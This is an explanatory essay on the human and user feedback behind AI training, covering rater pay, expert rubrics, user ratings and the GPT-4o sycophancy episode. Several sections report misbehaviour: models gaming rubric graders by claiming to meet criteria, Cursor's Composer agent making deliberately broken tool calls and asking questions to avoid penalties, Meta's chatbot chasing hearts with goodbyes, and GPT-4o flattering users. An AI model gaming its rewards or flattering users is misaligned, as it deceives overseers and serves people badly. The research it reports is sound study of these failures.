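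The paid workers' overall preference for agreeable answers is still strong enough to matter in training. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. Excluding ties, workers preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, which would correspond to a reward difference of about 0.35 points if nothing else differed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement with reward. The model might then agree with invalid claims too.

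*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that the bias favours whatever position the user has taken. A reward model can therefore learn it from politically balanced data, such as one conversation with a supporter of a policy and another with an opponent, so including both sides of every controversy would not solve the problem.

Open reward models sometimes favor a wrong answer because the user suggested it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on multiple-choice questions where they had scored the right answer higher. When the user suggested a wrong answer to an MMLU question, the reward models changed their ranking in 22% to 55% of cases. The researchers tried to remove this tendency by deleting the internal signal associated with agreement. In one reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, this reduced the rate on MMLU from 50% to 36% but raised it on school mathematics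 from 76% to 89%.

Raters are not the only source of flattery, and users' own ratings contributed to a well-known case with GPT-4o in 2025.

### The Surge AI list

Workers who write or check answers often look things up, and vendors can decide which sources they use. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on a spreadsheet from the data-labelling company Surge AI, whose workers were helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. The spreadsheet listed websites the workers could use and websites they had to avoid. The work was meant to make the models sound more human, avoid offensive statements and cite documents more accurately.

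The list permitted more than 120 sites, including Bloomberg, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the US National Archives and ten American universities, according to the extract in *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025). *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* (Tom's Guide) reports more than 50 banned sites, including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal*, Reddit, Stanford University and the publisher Wiley.

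Tom's Guide guesses that the bans reflected copyright or licensing concerns, and Reddit had sued Anthropic. Those concerns can't fully explain the bans, because many permitted sites also restrict the use of their content. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and the financial firm Morningstar, all on the permitted list, said they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their data for training.

Anthropic said it had not known about the document and that the vendor had created it without Anthropic's involvement, according to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*. Surge AI declined to comment on who had made the list. It had left the spreadsheet and other project documents open to anyone with the link, and locked them after Business Insider contacted it. Surge AI said it took data security seriously and was looking into the matter.

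Nobody has measured the list's effect on Claude. A ban on using Reddit for fine-tuning would not keep Reddit out of the pretraining data. But a worker who checks medical answers against the Mayo Clinic's website will probably favour its advice, and perhaps its way of explaining things. The European template's list of crawled domains would not show this influence, because the worker visits the site in a browser rather than using a crawler.

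Surge AI also wrote rules about what a chatbot may say. The magazine *Inc.* found its safety guidelines from July 2024, which covered subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence. Futurism reports that contractors had to apply these rules to difficult cases for chatbots such as Claude. If Anthropic's account of the website list is right, a vendor can make decisions that affect a model without its developer knowing.

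### Who does the work, and for how much

Kenya became the best-known location for this work after a *TIME* magazine investigation in January 2023. OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco company, to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse as training data for a toxic-text filter. The most junior workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, according to BigDATAwire's account of the investigation. Sama defended its pay, saying a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour, and listed benefits such as counselling and free meals. Workers told *TIME* that productivity targets made the counselling hard to use. Sama had ended the contract in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project involved some illegal images, which OpenAI attributed to a miscommunication.

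Conditions were still in dispute in 2026. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography and then worked a second job writing sexual messages for supposed chatbots. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better pay, mental health care and looser non-disclosure agreements. Koebler reports that many of these workers earn only a few dollars a day. Former workers have repeatedly sued Sama over low pay and psychological harm. In an earlier dispute over moderators for Facebook, the company denied wrongdoing and said it put its employees' health and well-being first.

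Some of these jobs, such as content moderation and labelling for filters, are not directly comparable with ranking a chatbot's answers. The American survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity also covers a mix of jobs, including rating search results. The organisers recruited its 160 respondents through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may be overrepresented.

Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. Many still valued the work because they could do it from home around an illness, a disability or childcare. Professionals who write specialised tasks can earn far more. In OpenAI's 2022 survey, 17 of the 19 workers who replied said their pay was fair, but they worked closely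 with the researchers and were answering questions from their client.

Some complaints also concern data quality. More than half of the workers with a target time for each task found it too short for accurate work. One former Outlier worker described having five minutes to read an essay, grade it and write feedback. Only 14% of respondents found their employer's standards completely clear. In late 2024, Google reportedly began telling raters without the right expertise to judge the parts of an answer they understood instead of passing the task on. A hurried rater who can't check the facts has to rely on visible features such as length, layout and tone. This could strengthen the biases in reward models, though the survey did not test that.

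Several disputes concern whether workers are employees or independent contractors, who in the US generally have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. The encyclopedia article *Surge AI* cites a May 2025 *Los Angeles Times* report on accusations that the company had wrongly classified its workers as contractors.

Anthropic does not disclose its vendors, its instructions to them or what the workers earn, according to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Anthropic calls details of its human-generated data proprietary. It says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay, and it sets well-being standards for vendors. Without pay figures or outside inspections, outsiders cannot tell how well those commitments work.

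### What models have taken over by 2026

Models now write most ordinary example answers, at least where developers publish enough detail to tell, as with Olmo 3. DeepSeek also needed few human annotations.

The study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues also shows how language models have taken over some of the judging that people used to do. People labelled 398 examples to check the language model used as the grader, and its judgments matched theirs on about 92% of them. The model then graded 41,783 examples from the three preference datasets.

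Developers still use human ratings. Anthropic says in its current notice on training that people evaluate several answers to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The company also trains models on written examples and on a set of principles. Meta, SpacexAI and OpenAI also mention human workers in their training-data summaries, but none of the three publishes the share of examples or judgements that come from people.

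Using a model instead of human raters does not necessarily remove the raters' biases. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma model compared answers using Anthropic's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, but its choices still favored agreement with the user. The researchers had built their reward model from named qualities, each with its own weight, so they could see that sycophancy had a positive weight. When they changed that weight to a penalty, the language models they trained were less influenced by whether the user had said they liked a text.

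## Domain experts: rubrics, hard problems and simulated workplaces

A rater who compares two financial analyses may pick the more polished one and miss an error that an accountant would catch. Programming is easier to judge because a computer can run a model's code and check the result, so the model can learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a legal memo or an advertising campaign. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars trying to create such a test. They pay professionals to write down in detail what counts as good work in their field.

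These professionals also write problems that models cannot yet solve and build simulated workplaces for models to practise in. One project often combines all of this work.

### Hard problems

Developers often want only tasks their current model gets wrong, which workers call "stumpers". The expert writes a request, lets the model try it and revises the request until the model fails. The expert then writes the answer the model should have given. Some projects also ask for every step of the reasoning, phrased like a chatbot's own reasoning. If the right answer is a number or a name, a verifier can check later attempts against it. Otherwise the task also needs a rubric.

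Problems that stump models take time to find because models fail at unexpected tasks. According to 凤凰网, a model that can answer advanced physics questions may still give a traveller a route that requires changing between two railway lines that never meet.

A pass-or-fail problem can also be too hard, because reinforcement learning needs a mixture of successes and failures. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the probability that G attempts all get the same score, and so teach the model nothing, if each succeeds with probability p:

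P(all attempts get the same score) = pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model has a 10% success rate on a problem, all eight attempts fail in 43% of groups, and those groups are wasted. At a success rate of 1%, 92% are wasted. The most useful stumpers are therefore those the model occasionally solves. Stumpers lose their value as models improve, so developers have a reason to keep buying new ones.

### A rubric at work

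A rubric lists criteria that a grader can check separately when judging an answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, released about 20,000 medical questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

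The table applies a shortened version of this rubric to two invented answers. Answer A calculates the full dose and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | No | Yes |
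| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **2.0 / 5.3 = 0.38** | **2.9 / 5.3 = 0.55** |

A grader model supplies the verdicts, and the reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets divided by the total weight:

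reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the grader judges that the answer meets it and 0 if not. The safer answer scores higher, but the answer that recommends five times the reference dose still gets 0.38, because failing one criterion doesn't cancel the credit for the others. Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the grader read the whole rubric and give one mark from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. The exact weights seem to matter little. In one comparison, a model trained without them scored 38.8% on a medical benchmark, and one trained with them scored 37.2%.

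### From the score to the model

As with Olmo 3, the training program subtracts the group's mean from each reward. Gunjal and colleagues used a common version of reinforcement learning that also divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

They generated 16 answers per question, but four are enough to show the effect. If two further answers to the bicarbonate question score 0.60 and 0.87, the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.18. The advantages are then about −1.3 for answer A, −0.3 for answer B, 0 for the third and +1.5 for the fourth. Training therefore makes the fourth answer more likely. It makes answer B less likely, even though B is safer than A, because the other two answers scored higher.

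Partial credit also reduces the waste that pass-or-fail problems cause. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. The model made eight attempts at each question, and a pass-or-fail reward gave the attempts different scores for only 6.5% of questions. Combining the rubric score with an automatic measure of the search results raised this to 44% and improved one measure of search quality by up to 6%. The test used general-knowledge questions rather than financial ones. The automatic measure also gave partial credit, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the experts.

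The experts' time is the expensive part of grading with rubrics, since a model can apply a finished rubric cheaply. In *Autorubric* (2026), grading a trial run of 402 prompts, with about seven expert-curated criteria per prompt, cost roughly $12.

### Simulated workplaces

Developers can use a rubric to grade a finished memo, but office work also involves finding the right file, reading old emails and entering figures in the right spreadsheet. They train models on these steps in simulated workplaces.

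Mercor, a company that recruits experts to make training data, calls one form of this work "world-building". 凤凰网 describes teams of consultants, lawyers or bankers who get email accounts, calendars and a chat app, and act out a project together at an invented company. One such company was a mining firm considering a move into data centres. A team may produce a hundred or more documents, including presentations, meeting notes and forecasts. Another team then writes tasks set in this fictional company that a model fails, along with ideal answers and rubrics. One worker recalled several 16-hour days in a row. One team's name included the number 133, which suggests there are many such worlds.

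The model also needs software to use. In 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications, according to Mercor's chief executive in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). In a copy of an application, a model can send a wrong invoice or delete a customer's file without harming anyone, and the developer can reset everything before the next attempt. A program can check some parts of the result, such as a figure in a spreadsheet, while a grader with a rubric judges others, such as a memo.

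Neither Foody's statement nor OpenAI's account of working with professionals on GPT-6 Astra gives a figure for how much such data improved a model. The best public evidence is about rubrics for written answers.

### Evidence that expert judgement helps

Much of that evidence relies on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, reports that 262 physicians with experience in 60 countries helped develop the test's 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for them. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. They also remained unreliable in emergencies and when they needed to ask for more information.

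Gunjal and colleagues used part of HealthBench to train a 7-billion-parameter model in different ways, and tested the results on 1,000 other conversations:

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
| An overall mark from a grader with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
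| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, made from reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics were much more useful than overall marks, and human-written rubrics did better than those a model wrote unaided. But when a model was given reference answers, its rubrics were at least as good as the human-written ones. Experts can apparently contribute their knowledge by writing sample answers as well as by listing criteria.

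The poor result for imitation is surprising. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) reports that HealthBench's human-written answers do not score highly on the benchmark's own rubrics, which may be one reason. Physicians may find it easier to list everything a good answer needs than to write one that includes it all, or the rubrics may require more than a good doctor would say.

The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers during training and in the main tests, so some of the gains may reflect that grader's biases. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, also improved by up to 7% compared with training on overall marks. The grader's biases are less likely to explain that result because the questions have fixed answers.

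### Expert-written and model-written rubrics in 2026

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the better answer in each of 1,147 difficult pairs. The models were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. When writing rubrics, the models could turn explicit instructions into criteria but often missed implied requirements, such as including places to rest on a walking tour for elderly people. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary answers, because the researchers looked for pairs that were hard to judge, such as those in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident.

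Generated rubrics show a similar weakness in specialised subjects. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) tested a rubric generator on three financial benchmarks. For between 41% and 81% of the experts' criteria, the generator produced a matching criterion that included the expected value. Competing generators usually named the right topic but left out the value. A criterion such as "states the company's debt" rewards any number, right or wrong. In law, the review *SoK* (2026) reports that generated rubrics have so far fallen short of expert ones, although the models in those comparisons did not have a reference solution. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that generated rubrics tend to reward general qualities, such as clarity and relevance, over facts that matter for the task.

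Tkachenko and colleagues tried to narrow the gap without asking experts for criteria. Their system, from Handshake AI, has a model draft five rubrics and tests them on answers from a strong model and a weak one. It keeps the draft that best separates the two, looks for flaws that the criteria miss, and removes criteria that weak or evasive answers can satisfy. The team then ranked answers from eight models with the generated rubrics and with experts' rubrics. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.43, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

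Even so, training a 9-billion-parameter model on the generated rubrics raised its score by 20.5% on 500 new HealthBench prompts, graded by physicians' criteria. A rubric can therefore be useful for training even if it often disagrees with an expert's. The experiment included no model trained on the physicians' own rubrics, so it does not show how much better those would have been. The generator also had human-written sample answers. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts review every generated rubric. That advice suits their employer, Handshake, which also recruits people to produce training data, but the low correlation supports it.

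### Good scores for bad answers

Models trained with reinforcement learning learn to exploit their grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three leading models check whether the trained model had met the criteria for which it had newly gained credit. In medicine, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

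On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader reached its best score after 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong grader improved until the end of training. This adds to the doubt about the results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which used the same weak grader.

The errors fell into three groups of similar size. A grader might accept half of a criterion that requires two things, credit a statement that the answer only implied, or accept a related but different idea. The first mistake is easy to make with the bicarbonate rubric. One criterion requires the steps to 780 mEq and then the lower dose, and answer A gives only the steps. If a grader accepted the steps alone, answer A's reward would rise from 0.38 to 0.51, close to that of the safer answer.

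Models can also get higher marks by claiming to have met the criteria. For *OPD Before RL* (2026), researchers flagged such answers and had a grader mark them again, with instructions to quote supporting text and not to reward the claim alone, and scores fell. In one run, after 600 steps, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between them.

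A better grader does not help when the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare the medical model trained with the strong grader against the original. The trained model was rated better on 85.8% of prompts when the judges used the rubrics, but the original was rated better on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.1 points more complete, but 0.9 points less accurate and 2.9 points less concise.

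The likely cause is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and less than 9% depended on truth or on leaving something out. Listing what an answer should include is easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead. These rubrics were model-written, but HealthBench's physicians also put 76% of their weight on things to include. The evidence is only correlational, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

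*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) combines 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broader ones, so that a model gains less by ticking off details. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect the problem during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger grader from another model family marks the same kind of answers as the training grader, and a widening gap between their scores is a warning.

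### Narrow coverage and hidden use of AI

Experts have covered some professions far more than others. Developers keep their training tasks secret, so the closest public measure is Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which compares 29 tests of AI agents with an official list of American jobs. The tests cover only 924 of 18,797 work tasks. They include tasks from 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 in clinical healthcare, and they cover many of the tasks lawyers do but few that legal secretaries do.

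Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The company sells data to fill such gaps, so it benefits from a high estimate. It also admits that its list of tests is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. The pattern is still plausible, because developers have most reason to pay for data on large, well-paid professions.

Some experts also use AI to do their work. 凤凰网 interviewed a retail specialist whose time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change a prompt so that they could not answer it. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, had it rewrite the prompt.

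Data companies forbid experts from submitting chatbot-generated work, and employees describe a constant struggle to filter it out. Using a chatbot to find its own weak spots can be reasonable, at least if someone checks that it really fails. A chatbot-written rubric is a bigger problem when the developer has paid for an expert's view, because it may omit the implied requirements and exact values that models tend to miss.

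### The market in late 2026

Mercor has become the most prominent company selling expert data. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 as a recruitment platform that used AI to interview software engineers, and it changed its business when AI developers asked for help finding professionals. In November 2026 it announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double the previous year's. While the company was still negotiating the deal, Nieva (2026) estimated in *Empresa de etiquetado de datos con IA, Mercor, busca recaudar 500 mdd* that it would bring each founder's fortune to $4.3 billion.

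The companies' worker counts are hard to compare. Foody writes of more than five million experts in Mercor's network "getting paid" to train models. But Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day in total, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in The Star. That is about $133 per contractor, though many probably work only part of the day. Most of the five million must therefore be people who registered or worked at some point but are not working now. Scale AI advertises more than 700,000 people with degrees, and Surge AI mentions Supreme Court litigators and musicians with platinum records.

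Pay can exceed $150 an hour, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), far above the $15 median in the American survey of data workers. But the work is unreliable. 凤凰网 follows Katya, a marketing writer who answered an advertisement offering at least $45 an hour. She wrote prompts, ideal answers and rubrics for two days before the project stopped without warning, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. A later project offered $8 an hour less for nearly the same work, and also required her to find problems the model couldn't solve, with no extra time. Almost every Mercor worker in the feature said that demands rose, deadlines shortened and pay fell as projects went on.

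Software records their hours to the second and may deduct time it classifies as unproductive. A television writer said he turned it off and worked unpaid so he wouldn't seem slow. The companies say they need the software to record hours accurately and to catch people who use AI.

Workers usually do not know which developer they are working for, and their contracts forbid them to tell even colleagues if they find out. Security breaches can still expose the data. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta as a customer after a breach. A vendor that works for rival developers may hold confidential tasks from several of them, and these could show what each company wants its next model to do. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand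 for AI Training Data Grows*.

### Whether experts are training their replacements

Many of the workers believe they are helping to eliminate their own professions. A screenwriter told 凤凰网 that an Emmy-winning documentary maker had compared the job to being handed a shovel to dig your own grave. Katya had already lost writing work to AI, and the television writer had learned that his former employer was drafting episodes with ChatGPT. Both took the training jobs because they needed the money. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) makes the same complaint about the start-ups that hire them.

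Foody answers that Mercor has created "a new category of work". In his view, demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve, because every job will need its own agents and each company works differently. More than 800 occupations in the United States still include work on which nobody has tested a model, and he expects people to work alongside agents rather than be replaced by them. Handshake has also said it has a responsibility to help the people in its network take part in the AI economy.

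The two sides are partly talking about different things. Mercor's payments show that the new work exists, but not that it will last or replace a salaried career. An expert can earn money from a rubric while colleagues who never worked for Mercor lose work to the model trained with it. But the writers in the feature lost their earlier jobs to ordinary chatbots before they had contributed any data. Refusing data work would probably not have saved those jobs, and one person's refusal now would have little effect because a vendor can hire someone else with the same skills.

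## Users: conversations, ratings and behaviour as training data

Users bring real tasks for free, while experts have to invent realistic ones. Users also often show whether an answer was good by rating it, correcting it or asking again. All five companies that completed the European template reported training on data from users.

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for a function that averages a list of numbers, and the function crashes when the list is empty. She gives the answer a thumbs-down, complains, and finally repairs the code herself. Each step leaves a record that a developer can use differently:

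| Event in the log | What a developer can make of it |
|---|---|
| Her request | A prompt, for which a model or a paid writer supplies a better answer |
| Her thumbs-down | A label that teaches a reward model to score such answers lower |
| Her complaint about empty lists | Evidence of which part of the answer was wrong |
| Her repaired code | An example answer for supervised fine-tuning |
| Her leaving the chat | Very little, because satisfied users leave too |

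### From a log to training data

The developer first checks whether the account type and settings allow training, then tries to remove personal details. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data, according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. OpenAI promises only "steps to reduce the amount of personal information" in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Neither company publishes how much personal information remains.

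The next step is selection, because most logs contain little feedback. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, the collection that also supplied prompts for Olmo 3. The model labelled 17% as criticism of the previous answer, only 1% as praise and the other 82% as neutral. Most of the neutral messages that the team checked by hand were unrelated new requests.

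According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers look for poor answers in a subset of chats and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

### Learning from the next message

Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages to train reward models. They labelled 186,000 answers on a four-level scale, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to predict the level. The larger model scored 69.7% on a test of whether a reward model can ignore attractive style and choose the correct answer, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. But on RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best conventional model. For the same amount of feedback, collecting it from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

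A complaint does not always mean that the answer was bad, because users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. The team had a model find and correct 572 labels based on such complaints, about 0.3% of the dataset. The correction raised the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring justified refusals from 28.5% to 90.4%. However, it also made the model favour refusals too often, lowering its accuracy at preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless from 97.0% to 72.0%.

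Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. They show the language model the user's next message, o, and recalculate the probability of every token in the earlier answer y to the conversation x:

signal for token i = log(π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive signal and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. In the team's example, a user wants a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence and complains. With invented numbers, the complaint might raise the probability the model gives "YES" from 0.70 to 0.90, a signal of +0.25, and lower the probability of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.06, a signal of −2.3. The model therefore learns to keep the answer and drop the rest of the sentence. The model serves as its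 own teacher, with the user's reaction as extra information.

Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations produced modest gains. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on following precise instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a test of chat quality. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points in chat quality but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in these conversations, so the Qwen models were learning from users' reactions to other models' mistakes. Under idealised assumptions, the method trains a model to maximise whatever the user wants, which suggests that a user who demands flattery could teach it to flatter.

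### Accepted suggestions and repaired code

Users of coding tools react to almost everything the tools propose. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple way of recording these reactions, in which pressing Tab counts as acceptance and any other edit, or ten seconds without pressing Tab, counts as rejection.

The company Cursor uses such reactions to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain give a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, then:

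expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model learns to show a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above 25%. Each update requires user reactions to the latest version, and releasing a version and collecting that data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to reject.

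Acceptance can also be a misleading target. GitHub found that it favoured large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and began to also count how many suggested characters stay in the code (*The road to better completions*).

Tencent Cloud trains on the code programmers eventually write. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records the text on either side of the cursor when a coding tool makes a suggestion. It waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, then saves whatever code is now between those two pieces of text. A language model trims this to the part the programmer needed at the time, and another check removes faulty code and passwords. Some examples are deliberately empty, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best, and too many empty examples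 made the model too reluctant to make suggestions.

Over five months, the acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it was 25.0% for the old model and 37.6% for the new one. The internal figures come from different months, so changes in programmers' habits may have contributed to the rise. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the final code may be a quick workaround rather than a good solution.

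Cursor has extended the approach to Composer, an agent that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an updated version as often as every five hours, each trained on billions of tokens of interactions. In a comparison run on live users, 2.28% more of the agent's edits survived in the code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

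Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding interactions in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so the agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor then started counting these calls as failures. The agent also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written, and Cursor had to change the reward again. The team argues that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, who notice when the work does not get done. This argument is more convincing for code than for conversation, where users may enjoy an answer that serves them badly.

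### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when Meta trains a chatbot to get more heart reactions. Users of Meta AI leave a heart on only about 0.1% of answers. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They did not train on return visits directly because it is hard to connect a visit next week with one particular answer.

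They trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict the probability of a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users:

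| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in the last row is well established, but the 9.7% in the middle row could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 19%. Even that range assumes the prompts are independent, but one person may have sent many of them.

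The answers became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Meta had picked hearts as a sign that people would come back, but users often leave one at the end of a conversation. Messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, so the model learned to end conversations by saying goodbye. In one conversation, the most heavily trained version kept saying goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

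The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave low scores to some justified refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used every week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a quick remedy. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

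OpenAI published two explanations within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Memory of past chats made the problem worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general.

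The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI attributed its model's sycophancy to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI was more cautious, calling its explanation an early assessment in which several changes "may have played a part". It published no comparison with a model trained without the reward based on those ratings.

OpenAI's tests before release covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users also tried the update and seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, the same signal it had just added to training, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing that users were rewarding flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway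 because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good, and to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also planned early trials with volunteers, clearer announcements of small updates and more weight on long-term satisfaction. Another remedy was to let users choose between personalities. One of these, Nerdy, was later the source of the goblin references that spread through OpenAI's models.

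### Manipulating the users who reward it

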